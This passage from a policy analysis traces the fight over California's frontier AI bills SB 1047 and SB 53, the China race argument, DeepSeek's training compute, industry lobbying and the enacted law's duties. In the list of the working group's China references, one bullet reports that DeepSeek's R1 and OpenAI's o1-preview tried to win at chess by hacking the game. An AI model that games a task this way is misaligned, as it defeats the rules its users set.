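| Second round, if it cost the same | 0.6 × 10^24 | 0.6% |
| Total | 4.5 × 10^24 | 4.5% |

The reinforcement learning figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they are too small to change the result. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch found this implausible, and DeepSeek would have crossed the threshold only if it had used more than twenty times the computing it reported.

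V3 was also far below SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming that it rented its chips for $2 an hour each. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but SB 1047 counted only the computing cost of training.

The final version of SB 1047 would therefore not have covered V3 or R1, even if DeepSeek had been based in San Francisco. This supports one part of the China race argument, that a Chinese company could get close to the frontier without taking on any of the bill's duties. But an American company that used DeepSeek's published methods at the same scale would also have been exempt. The bill would have burdened companies that tried to stay ahead by training much larger models, and in 2024 the largest known models were American.

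### Two readings of the release

R1 strengthened the claim that the American lead was small. Tim Fist, of the think tank IFP, told a House committee in 2025 that some people had called the release a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. He described China as distributing models "close to the frontier globally, fast, and for free". People used DeepSeek's app more than 800 million times in March 2025, compared with 5 billion uses of ChatGPT.

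A shorter lead also made any delay matter more, since two weeks is about 3 percent of eighteen months but about 8 percent of six. By then, companies were asking the federal government to override state rules. Just Security identified federal preemption of state AI laws as a common theme in the comments that companies, research groups and others sent the Trump administration in March 2025.

The timing of the release supported the other side. California had no frontier safety law for American companies to blame. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, after DeepSeek released V3. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* attributed DeepSeek's progress to the incentive that OpenAI's o1 gave competitors to build reasoning models, and to DeepSeek's focus on efficiency under American chip export limits. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the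 Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* also emphasized efficient design under hardware constraints.

Ion Stoica had expected SB 1047 to let foreign open-source models overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, but something close to this happened within three months. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on all six benchmarks the company highlighted, although Meta had used at least nine times as much training compute.

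This does not show that SB 1047 would have been harmless. China could catch up without the bill, but it might have caught up faster if the bill had become law. R1 provided evidence about the size of the lead, but not about how long safety tests or audits would delay an American developer.

### The working group

Newsom had asked for expert advice on the day of the veto. Three academics led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly criticized SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a December update, the group promised a draft, a comment period and a final report by summer 2025 (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024).

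The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment. Singer gave the group expertise on China, although Newsom had asked for an analysis of frontier models and their risks. Stoica was among the experts who reviewed the draft.

The draft came out on 18 March 2025. In the announcement, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025), Newsom said he wanted AI to advance safely in a way that "maintains our economic dominance". He was talking about California, as he apparently had been at Dreamforce, and the announcement does not mention China. The draft received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

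### What the final report recommended

The final report appeared on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify", and made recommendations in five areas:

- Transparency: developers should publish more about their training data, safety practices, security, testing before release, and the effects of their models once in use. On a 2024 index of openness, major developers averaged 31 percent for how they reduced risks and 15 percent for downstream impact.
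- Whistleblowers: legal protection could extend to contractors, and to reports of dangerous conduct that breaks no law, such as releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy.
- Outside evaluation: independent researchers who test models in the public interest should have a legal safe harbor, because companies' terms of service often prohibit such work.
- Incident reporting: developers should have to report certain harms to the government, while users could do so voluntarily. The list of harms should be short at first.
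- Thresholds: lawmakers should match the test for who is covered to the purpose of the rule, and be able to change both the number and the measure.

Bommasani and colleagues advised against thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees, because small companies can build influential and risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek". They also advised against using training compute alone, though it could serve as an easy first filter. V3 illustrates the problem, since its training used one-thirtieth of the threshold amount of compute. SB 53 would nevertheless combine a compute threshold with a test of company revenue.

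The DeepSeek example assumes that a California law should cover a Chinese developer. Bommasani and colleagues did not discuss how the state could enforce such a law in China, so their example does not answer the objection that only American developers would bear the burden.

One of the expert report's recommendations is relevant to the security version of the argument. The report called it a "clear priority" for developers to disclose how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. But the recommendation did not mention foreign governments, and it was weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to have protections in place. A company could comply by describing mediocre security, although the embarrassment might push it to improve.

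### China and competitiveness in the final report

Most of the report's references to China are incidental:

- Three of its eight examples of frontier models are Chinese: DeepSeek's R1 and models from Alibaba and Tencent.
- China is on a list of places with policies on general-purpose models, and on another of governments starting to set global standards.
- R1 is an example of an open-weight model, and of the falling amount of compute needed for a given level of performance.
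- R1 is also one of two models that tried to win at chess by hacking the game. The other was OpenAI's o1-preview.

None of these passages estimates the American lead or describes China as a threat to it. The main discussion of geopolitics is one paragraph in the introduction. That paragraph does not name China, but it cites an article about how the United States and China compete to promote their digital visions.

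In that paragraph, Bommasani and colleagues accepted that California's policy would affect "U.S. national competitiveness". They argued that American technology had succeeded through both rapid innovation and high standards of quality and safety. In their view, a serious failure could "fundamentally undermine the credibility of U.S. AI offerings" just as AI was spreading around the world, so well-designed rules could help American companies win customers abroad.

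Andreessen Horowitz had treated the competition with China as a race to build the most capable models, in which any burden on American developers was a loss. Bommasani and colleagues treated it as a competition over whose products the world trusts and adopts, without accepting or rejecting the firm's argument. Both kinds of competition exist, and a rule could help with one while hurting the other, but the report doesn't weigh them against each other.

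It does argue that the burden would be small, because companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use and publishing it would cost relatively little. More broadly, Bommasani and colleagues thought the industry was so far from best practice that it could become more transparent at "minimal, if any, cost" to goals such as innovation. This directly answers the claim that rules would slow American developers, but only for disclosure rules, and Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the delay or expense.

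The report contains the steps of an argument that transparency helps competitiveness, though no single passage puts them together. If companies have to publish their safety practices and outsiders can check them, careless companies will attract scrutiny. Companies will then compete to be safer, in what the report calls a "race to the top". Safer products will fail less often, which will protect the reputation of American AI abroad.

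Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence for the last one. The report's main example is seat belts, which the United States required in new cars from 1968 without making American carmakers less competitive than foreign ones. But foreign carmakers also had to fit seat belts in the cars they sold in America, whereas a Chinese AI company that sells only in China would not face California's rules. R1's success is also some evidence against the claim that safety wins customers, since it spread quickly by being cheap, capable and free to download.

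### Changes between March and June

At least part of the competitiveness argument was new in the final version. The report lists among its changes since the draft a discussion of "challenging geopolitical realities" and of how safety standards could strengthen the country's position. Some of the public comments had raised these subjects, but the summary of comments does not name the senders, so it is unclear whether the pressure came from industry. The draft had already mentioned China as a country with AI rules, according to CalMatters.

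The final version also added evidence that the dangers were growing, citing OpenAI's April 2025 statement that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It therefore made a stronger case both for acting and for considering America's international position.

The final report criticized the use of compute alone as a threshold more strongly than the draft had, but this was a change of emphasis. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a comment from the Institute for Law & AI, had agreed with the draft that compute combined with other measures was better than a test of company size. They also wanted thresholds to be updated regularly, and complained that SB 1047 had allowed adjustments only for inflation. They were wrong about SB 1047, since the final bill let a state agency change its compute thresholds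 from 2027.

### Criticism from both sides

Business groups mostly liked the draft. Megan Stokes of CCIA, which had opposed SB 1047, praised the draft's survey of existing laws. The Bay Area Council also welcomed the draft in *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI*. It warned that "onerous and excessive regulations" could hamper competitiveness, but did not name California's competitors.

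The sharper objections from this side came from supporters of open source. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* questioned whether California needed new AI rules, since existing laws could cover many of the problems. It also complained that the draft discussed open models only in connection with transparency and neglected their other benefits. It did not mention China or R1, though R1 would have been an obvious example of what America might lose by discouraging open releases. Other commenters thought the report was unfair to compare AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries, because AI companies already published safety reports voluntarily.

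Critics on the other side wanted firmer recommendations. Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. He also argued from competition, saying that if California did nothing, other states would set the terms and California would "cede its leadership". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported SB 1047, also wanted more specific proposals but called the draft progress.

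The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, supported the focus on transparency but worried about "transparency-washing", in which companies publish token information that doesn't help anyone hold them to account. It asked for disclosures detailed enough for experts to repeat a company's tests, and for outside evaluation before release. It pointed out that some companies had recently become less open under competitive pressure. That is a reason to require disclosure by law, but the group acknowledged that such requirements could cost companies more if meeting them delayed a model's release.

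Wiener said the draft struck "a thoughtful balance" and that his office was considering which of its recommendations to put into SB 53. After the legislature passed the bill in September, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, linked safety and competition more directly than the report had. He said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a release from Wiener's office, that "for America to win the AI race", Americans needed to know and trust that AI was safe.

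## The argument over SB 53 in 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1. For its first six months, the bill contained little for AI companies to oppose. By April it had two parts, both carried over from SB 1047. It would protect employees of frontier developers who reported catastrophic risks, and it would create a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Lofgren and Eshoo had supported both ideas while opposing SB 1047.

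Committee staff had received no timely opposition to the bill when they wrote the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April. The bill then applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. In a statement printed in the analysis, Wiener accused the new federal administration of "shredding the guardrails" on AI and said California could "demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". He was defending the state's leadership and did not yet have an argument about China to answer.

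CalCompute also addressed a 2024 complaint that SB 1047 would cut researchers off from the best models. The staff quoted a Washington Post report that Meta aimed to acquire 350,000 specialized chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. But the consortium could not start work until the legislature funded it. The Senate passed SB 53 unanimously in May.

### The attempt in Congress to bar state AI laws

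That spring, the argument about competition with China was more prominent in Washington than in Sacramento. The House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban threatened 20 existing laws and 30 pending proposals in California, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

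Supporters of the ban said a patchwork of state and local laws was making it harder for American firms to compete with China (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press, 2025). Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the Senate Commerce Committee, that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". The ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks also backed it.

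In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz had said that the duties in SB 1047 would come at a bad time in the competition with China. Supporters of the federal ban objected instead to the number of different state laws, whatever those laws required. They therefore needed to show that the laws conflicted, or that obeying several cost much more than obeying the strictest one. Altman's figure was the number of states, not the number of laws on frontier models. No state had a frontier safety law in force, although New York's legislature had just passed one, the RAISE Act, and sent it to the governor.

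Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Republican senators tried to save it by applying it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding, and then shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate removed it from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

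The 99 senators who voted to remove the ban did not necessarily all reject the argument about China. Cruz himself voted to remove it after his compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the ban, talked about protecting children and entertainers, which states had acted on but Congress had not.

Cruz used the argument about China against the moratorium's opponents. He listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with Newsom and a teachers' union leader, but did not mention the many Republican officials who had opposed it. Daniel Castro, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, made the more conventional argument in a statement quoted by StateScoop. He said the United States was in "a global race with countries like China" and should not "shackle its AI companies" with conflicting state rules.

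### Wiener's July expansion and the trade associations

Eight days after the Senate vote, Wiener turned SB 53 into a bill on the safety of frontier models. His release announcing the change, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, cited the vote and the recommendations of Newsom's working group. The bill would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. Wiener said it would write voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law and create "a level playing field".

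Trade associations now objected to the bill, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed long extracts from their letters in its July analysis. The Chamber of Progress warned that uncertainty about the bill's definitions could push AI development "out of state or abroad", but it did not name a country or give an example of a developer that might leave. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which Wiener had already replaced with the threshold of 10^26 operations.

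The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of technology trade groups, did cite a Chinese company, DeepSeek. It argued that the bill covered too few developers, since small companies could also build "hugely influential and potentially risky models." The coalition took the example and much of the wording from the working group's report. In 2024 the Chamber had used foreign competition to argue against SB 1047, warning that the bill would let other countries dominate AI.

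The coalition wanted the bill to cover models according to their risk. This would also have exempted some large developers' less dangerous models, so the coalition was not asking for stricter rules overall. It did not propose a threshold that DeepSeek would have met. V3's training compute was far below the bill's threshold, so covering it would have required a much lower threshold or a test of what models can do. The committee's staff listed R1 as an example of a frontier model, although the bill's threshold would have excluded it.

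The coalition also objected on security grounds. Wiener wanted developers to describe "in specific detail" how they protected unreleased model weights, which the coalition compared to a bank publishing the location of its cameras and the routines of its guards. Using disclosure to prevent theft does carry this risk, because a description detailed enough for outsiders to judge a company's security may also help an attacker. The bill let companies redact information to protect their cybersecurity, but redactions would also reduce what the public learned.

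In July Wiener accepted amendments that limited the bill to developers with annual revenue above $100 million and required independent audits from 2030. The committee then passed it 10–0.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom the clearest version of the China race argument in the fight over SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that companies in China were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulation had held back California's aerospace and technology industries. He did not name the bill or ask for a veto.

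Lehane asked California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if it did either of two things:

- sign a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had just said it would sign;
- enter into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed U.S. AI Safety Institute.

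He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from rules that large companies could more easily afford to follow. Zeff, who interviewed Wiener for TechCrunch in September, described the letter as arguing that AI companies should have to meet only federal standards. This description leaves out the European option, which matters for judging the argument about China.

Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, a California law would have given a company that followed the code little extra work and could have delayed it only slightly. OpenAI was also willing to accept those requirements in Europe, even though the code would not bind a Chinese company that sold only in China. OpenAI's complaint was therefore about duplicate and inconsistent rules, and Lehane gave no example of a conflict between California's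 proposals and the European code.

New York's RAISE Act is a better test of Lehane's claim, because it covered much the same risks as SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for the bill's final hearing in September, compared the two. New York would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours. California would have allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company could have met both deadlines by always using the shorter one. It would still have had to deal with two agencies and two sets of definitions, which would have taken some staff time, but Lehane did not estimate how much.

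The New York bill also had a stricter requirement, that developers put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Only New York or Congress could have relieved companies of that duty, even if California had accepted the European code.

Lehane's proposal would have done more than remove duplicate rules. Signing an agreement to let a federal agency test its models for national security risks could have excused a company from the state's requirements to publish a safety plan and protect whistleblowers, even if the agreement required neither. His case was stronger on the testing itself, where OpenAI's 2024 point about federal expertise still held.

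The next day, OpenAI (2025) argued publicly that states risked creating a patchwork out of "some subset of the 1,000" AI bills before their legislatures, and that consistent federal guidelines would help "maintain America's edge over the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers, because most bills fail and many concern other uses of AI. The Markup cited Stanford researchers' count of 131 state AI regulations enacted since 2016.

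Neither the letter nor the post contained evidence about how close China was. OpenAI could have cited the estimate of its lead that it had given federal officials earlier that year.

### Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Google

Andreessen Horowitz raised China directly in its letter against SB 1047, but its main public argument about state AI laws in September 2025 was constitutional. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) applied the firm's 2024 objection about interstate commerce to New York's RAISE Act, a Colorado law and a California bill on automated decisions (AB 1018), but not to SB 53. They wrote about "American competitiveness" and "global AI leadership", but the only Chinese company they mentioned was DeepSeek, in a list of developers that offer free models.

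They also changed the firm's position on whether companies could escape a state law. In a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter Ramaswamy had signed, the firm said developers could avoid that bill by moving out of California. Perault and Ramaswamy now wrote that companies could not escape the new laws "by simply choosing to exit a state", because developers cannot easily control where other people use their models. The laws were different, so the claims do not strictly contradict each other. The later claim would better support an argument about China, since a burden that American companies cannot avoid is more likely to slow them down, but Perault and Ramaswamy did not use it that way.

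Their evidence about costs came from a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. The study is weak evidence about SB 53's costs, because the bill's main duties applied only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that in August a16z and Y Combinator were also backing a "lobbying blitz" against New York's RAISE Act. In *Catching up on the current moment*, a later conversation among a16z policy staff, one of them recalled that a first attempt at federal preemption had failed in July and that there were "a couple more ahead in the fall".

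Meta had opposed SB 1047 but was almost friendly to SB 53. In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced safety with innovation and called the bill "a step in that direction". Only months earlier, Meta had wanted Congress to ban such state laws, so it may simply have preferred this bill to a stricter one.

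Google's position is harder to establish. Google had belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, but Meta and Anthropic had too, so membership is a poor guide to a company's view. Wiener told Zeff that some large AI companies, which he did not name, did not support the bill but were "not at war with it" as they had been with SB 1047.

Some of these companies and investors were also preparing to spend money on the 2026 elections. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta announced its own committee to support candidates for state office in California. Wiener said that companies used such committees "to try to intimidate elected officials" but that this pressure had never really affected his approach to policy. Legislators who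 voted on SB 53 could have worried that the committees would spend money against them, but the bill passed the Assembly 59–7.

### Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September, Anthropic became the first major AI company to endorse SB 53, as reported in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It had been more cautious about SB 1047. Anthropic (2025) agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about what states should do without federal rules.

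In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed "while vigorously competing at the frontier". It also warned that without a law, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Wiener had made the same point about voluntary commitments in 2024, and now a company that faced this temptation was making it too.

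Anthropic was also concerned about competition with China. In January 2025 Amodei published an essay arguing that DeepSeek's progress made strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China more important. Such controls are meant to protect the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, so Amodei could consistently support both them and SB 53 if he expected the bill to delay American developers only slightly. Concern about China therefore did not determine a company's position on the bill.

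Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its position. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so complying with the bill would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor that did neither. The promised "level playing field" would have included only companies that California could regulate. Lehane's point that Chinese companies would probably ignore state law still applied, though it mattered only if the bill's duties noticeably slowed American companies.

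### The September amendments and final passage

Wiener narrowed the bill again on 5 September. The table shows some of the changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed.

| Subject | After the July amendments | From 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above which the fullest duties applied | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
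| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who could change the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general, by regulation | Only the legislature, with advice from a state agency |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it caused death or injury |

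These changes reduced the delay and expense that the bill could cause. The new maximum penalty was $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Developers could publish the required report on a new model when they released it, so the bill imposed no waiting period, and they could include the report in documents they already produced.

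The last change in the table weakened the security version of the argument. If Chinese hackers copied an American model, the bill no longer required the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. The September text let the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative way to comply, provided they were at least as strict as SB 53. This was much narrower than Lehane's request, because neither a voluntary agreement with a federal agency nor the European code would have been enough. Anthropic and other companies also preferred federal standards, so the provision cannot be credited to OpenAI's letter alone.

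The California Chamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but wanted further changes. They repeated the point about DeepSeek, called the $1 million penalty excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also warned that the state would have to protect companies' confidential risk summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors". The concern was reasonable, because a collection of summaries from every large developer could interest a foreign intelligence service. The bill exempted the summaries from public records requests and required the state to restrict access to them, but it could not guarantee that the state's computers were secure.

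The Assembly passed the bill on 12 September and the Senate accepted the changes the next day.

### How the argument changed from 2024

OpenAI made the argument about China more forcefully than it had in 2024, while several other opponents of SB 1047 softened it or cited China for a different purpose.

| Company or group | On SB 1047 in 2024 | On SB 53 or state AI laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal rules would help the U.S. keep its advantage over China | Chinese companies would benefit from inconsistent state rules |
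| Andreessen Horowitz | Chinese competitors were "rapidly catching up" | State laws could harm competitiveness; no claim about China |
| California Chamber of Commerce | The bill would help "other countries" dominate AI | DeepSeek shows that small developers can be risky |
| Meta | The bill would deter innovation in California | The bill is a step toward balanced regulation |

Supporters of the federal ban still made the argument about China in Washington, where it could help defeat every state's AI laws at once. Five days after SB 53 passed, a House subcommittee held a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Thierer (2025) told the subcommittee in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads* that Congress needed to act promptly. Thierer worked for the R Street Institute, which had organized a letter against SB 1047.

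The evidence behind the argument barely improved. Better estimates of the American lead over China existed by 2025, but OpenAI did not cite them to Newsom. Opponents were more specific about the burden than in 2024, complaining about particular deadlines, quarterly reports and fines, but none estimated how long the bill would delay a model.

Andreessen Horowitz later acknowledged in *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) that judges hearing lawsuits over interstate commerce "almost never have the data" to weigh the costs of a state AI law against its benefits. Anyone who claims that such a law helps China needs much of the same data on costs.

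### Why the opposition was weaker

Wiener explained this by saying that SB 1047 had been "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 was "more of a transparency bill". The timing of the opposition supports him. SB 53 met no recorded opposition in April, when it contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Trade groups objected in July, after he added duties for developers, and became more conciliatory in September, after he reduced them. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who had since worked on AI policy in the White House, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices".

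Wiener also said that start-ups were "less engaged" because the bill focused on the largest companies. The $500 million revenue test gave founders like those who had signed Y Combinator's 2024 letter much less reason to worry. But some groups that spoke for start-ups still objected. After Newsom signed the bill, the American Innovators Network warned in *"Little Tech" Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that a patchwork of state rules would hurt small companies and American competitiveness. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said the law "risks squeezing out startups", as Project Liberty (2025) reported.

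The working group's report probably helped too. In 2024 opponents could say that the bill lacked an empirical basis. In 2025 the trade associations quoted the report throughout their letters and asked Wiener to follow it more closely, which made it harder for them to reject new rules altogether. Wiener used the report the same way with Newsom, telling Zeff that "the governor laid out a path, and we followed that path".

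Some opponents may also have saved their effort for Congress and New York, where they were spending time and money on campaigns for the federal ban and against the RAISE Act. But large companies can lobby in several places at once, and many had fought SB 1047 while also lobbying in Washington. The changes to the bill explain more, because they also account for the shift among trade associations that kept negotiating in Sacramento.

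DeepSeek succeeded while California had no AI safety law, which could have made the argument about China less convincing. But none of these opponents gave that as a reason for dropping the argument, and OpenAI used it more forcefully after R1 than before.

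## What SB 53 left out, and why

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to follow what they publish and to report serious incidents. It leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model, its required shutdown capability and its yearly audit. Wiener, his co-sponsors and legislative staff explained some of the changes by citing the working group's report, small companies or trade secrets. They did not explain several of the last cuts, and they did not cite competition with China as a reason for any change.

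### What the law requires

The enacted text, copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tests for who must comply. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

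The law is about catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

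The main provisions are these:

- Safety framework: a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. They include how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether to release a model, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft.
- Reports on new models: every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. A large one must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.
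- Internal use: a large frontier developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
- Incidents: every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.
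- Whistleblowers: a frontier developer may not retaliate against employees in safety roles for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.
- CalCompute: a 14-member consortium must plan the public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the work.
- Penalties: the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty, though their employees can sue over retaliation.

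The duty to follow the framework gives the law some force. If a company writes that only a few named employees can reach its model weights and then gives everyone access, the attorney general can seek a penalty even if nobody steals the weights. But each company sets its own standard, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

Secondary accounts disagree about the penalties. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations, which was the figure in the July amendments. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out, those amendments had three levels:

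- up to $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no serious danger;
- up to $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous;
- up to $1 million for a first violation that was both, and up to $10 million for later ones.

The final law's single $1 million limit on penalties is lower than the July version's limit for the worst repeat offenders, but a hundred times higher than its limit for minor mistakes. Under the July version, a company that unknowingly published a report late would have risked at most $10,000, and nothing if it corrected a first violation within 30 days. The final law has no grace period, although the penalty must depend on how severe the violation is.

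### SB 53 beside SB 1047

The table compares the law with the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test for critical harms before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow an approach to testing; summarize the results; no ban on release |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | No requirement |
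| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement; disclose the use of outside evaluators |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | No new liability for harm |
| Security | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers | Publish and follow the company's own practices for securing unreleased weights |
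| State access | Attorney general could read unredacted safety protocols and audit reports | No right to read redacted passages |
| Computing clusters | Operators must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

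The rule on computing clusters could have been useful against China. A Chinese company that rented enough American chips to train a covered model would have had to give the cluster's operator its identity, business purpose and payment details, and the attorney general could have asked for records. Anthropic had objected to this rule in 2024. Neither Wiener's statements on SB 53 nor the committee analyses explain why he left it out.

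### The penalty for a $100 million model

In its August 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz cited SB 1047's penalties, which were 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If that compute cost $100 million, the penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million for a first or later violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's threshold, the three amounts are 2 percent, 6 percent and 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. If the compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047's penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million, while SB 53's maximum would still be $1 million.

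But SB 1047's penalties would have been harder to impose. If a developer had failed to publish its safety protocol but caused no harm or imminent threat, it would have owed no penalty, although the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply. Under SB 53, the same kind of failure can cost a developer up to $1 million.

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* put the penalty for a mass-casualty event at $20,000 per life by dividing $1 million by 50 deaths. The calculation is misleading because the penalty is for breaking the law's rules on publishing, reporting and following a framework, not for causing the deaths. SB 53 leaves other laws in place, so victims could still sue for negligence.

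A fine of $1 million is too small to slow down a company with $500 million in revenue, so any delay SB 53 causes in the competition with China would have to come from the work of complying with it.

### A Chinese developer with users in California

SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies. For a Chinese company that offers a chatbot to Californians, the duties depend on its training compute and revenue:

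| Training compute | Revenue, including affiliates | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations or less | Any amount | None |
| More than 10^26 | $500 million or less | Basic reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
| More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | All duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

DeepSeek's R1 is in the first row because its training used about one-twentieth of the threshold amount of compute. A model from Alibaba or Tencent that exceeded the threshold would be in the last row even if the company's AI unit earned little, because affiliates' revenue counts. California might not know which row applies, since a developer can keep its training compute secret. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider how easily outsiders can verify who is covered when it recommends changes to the definitions.

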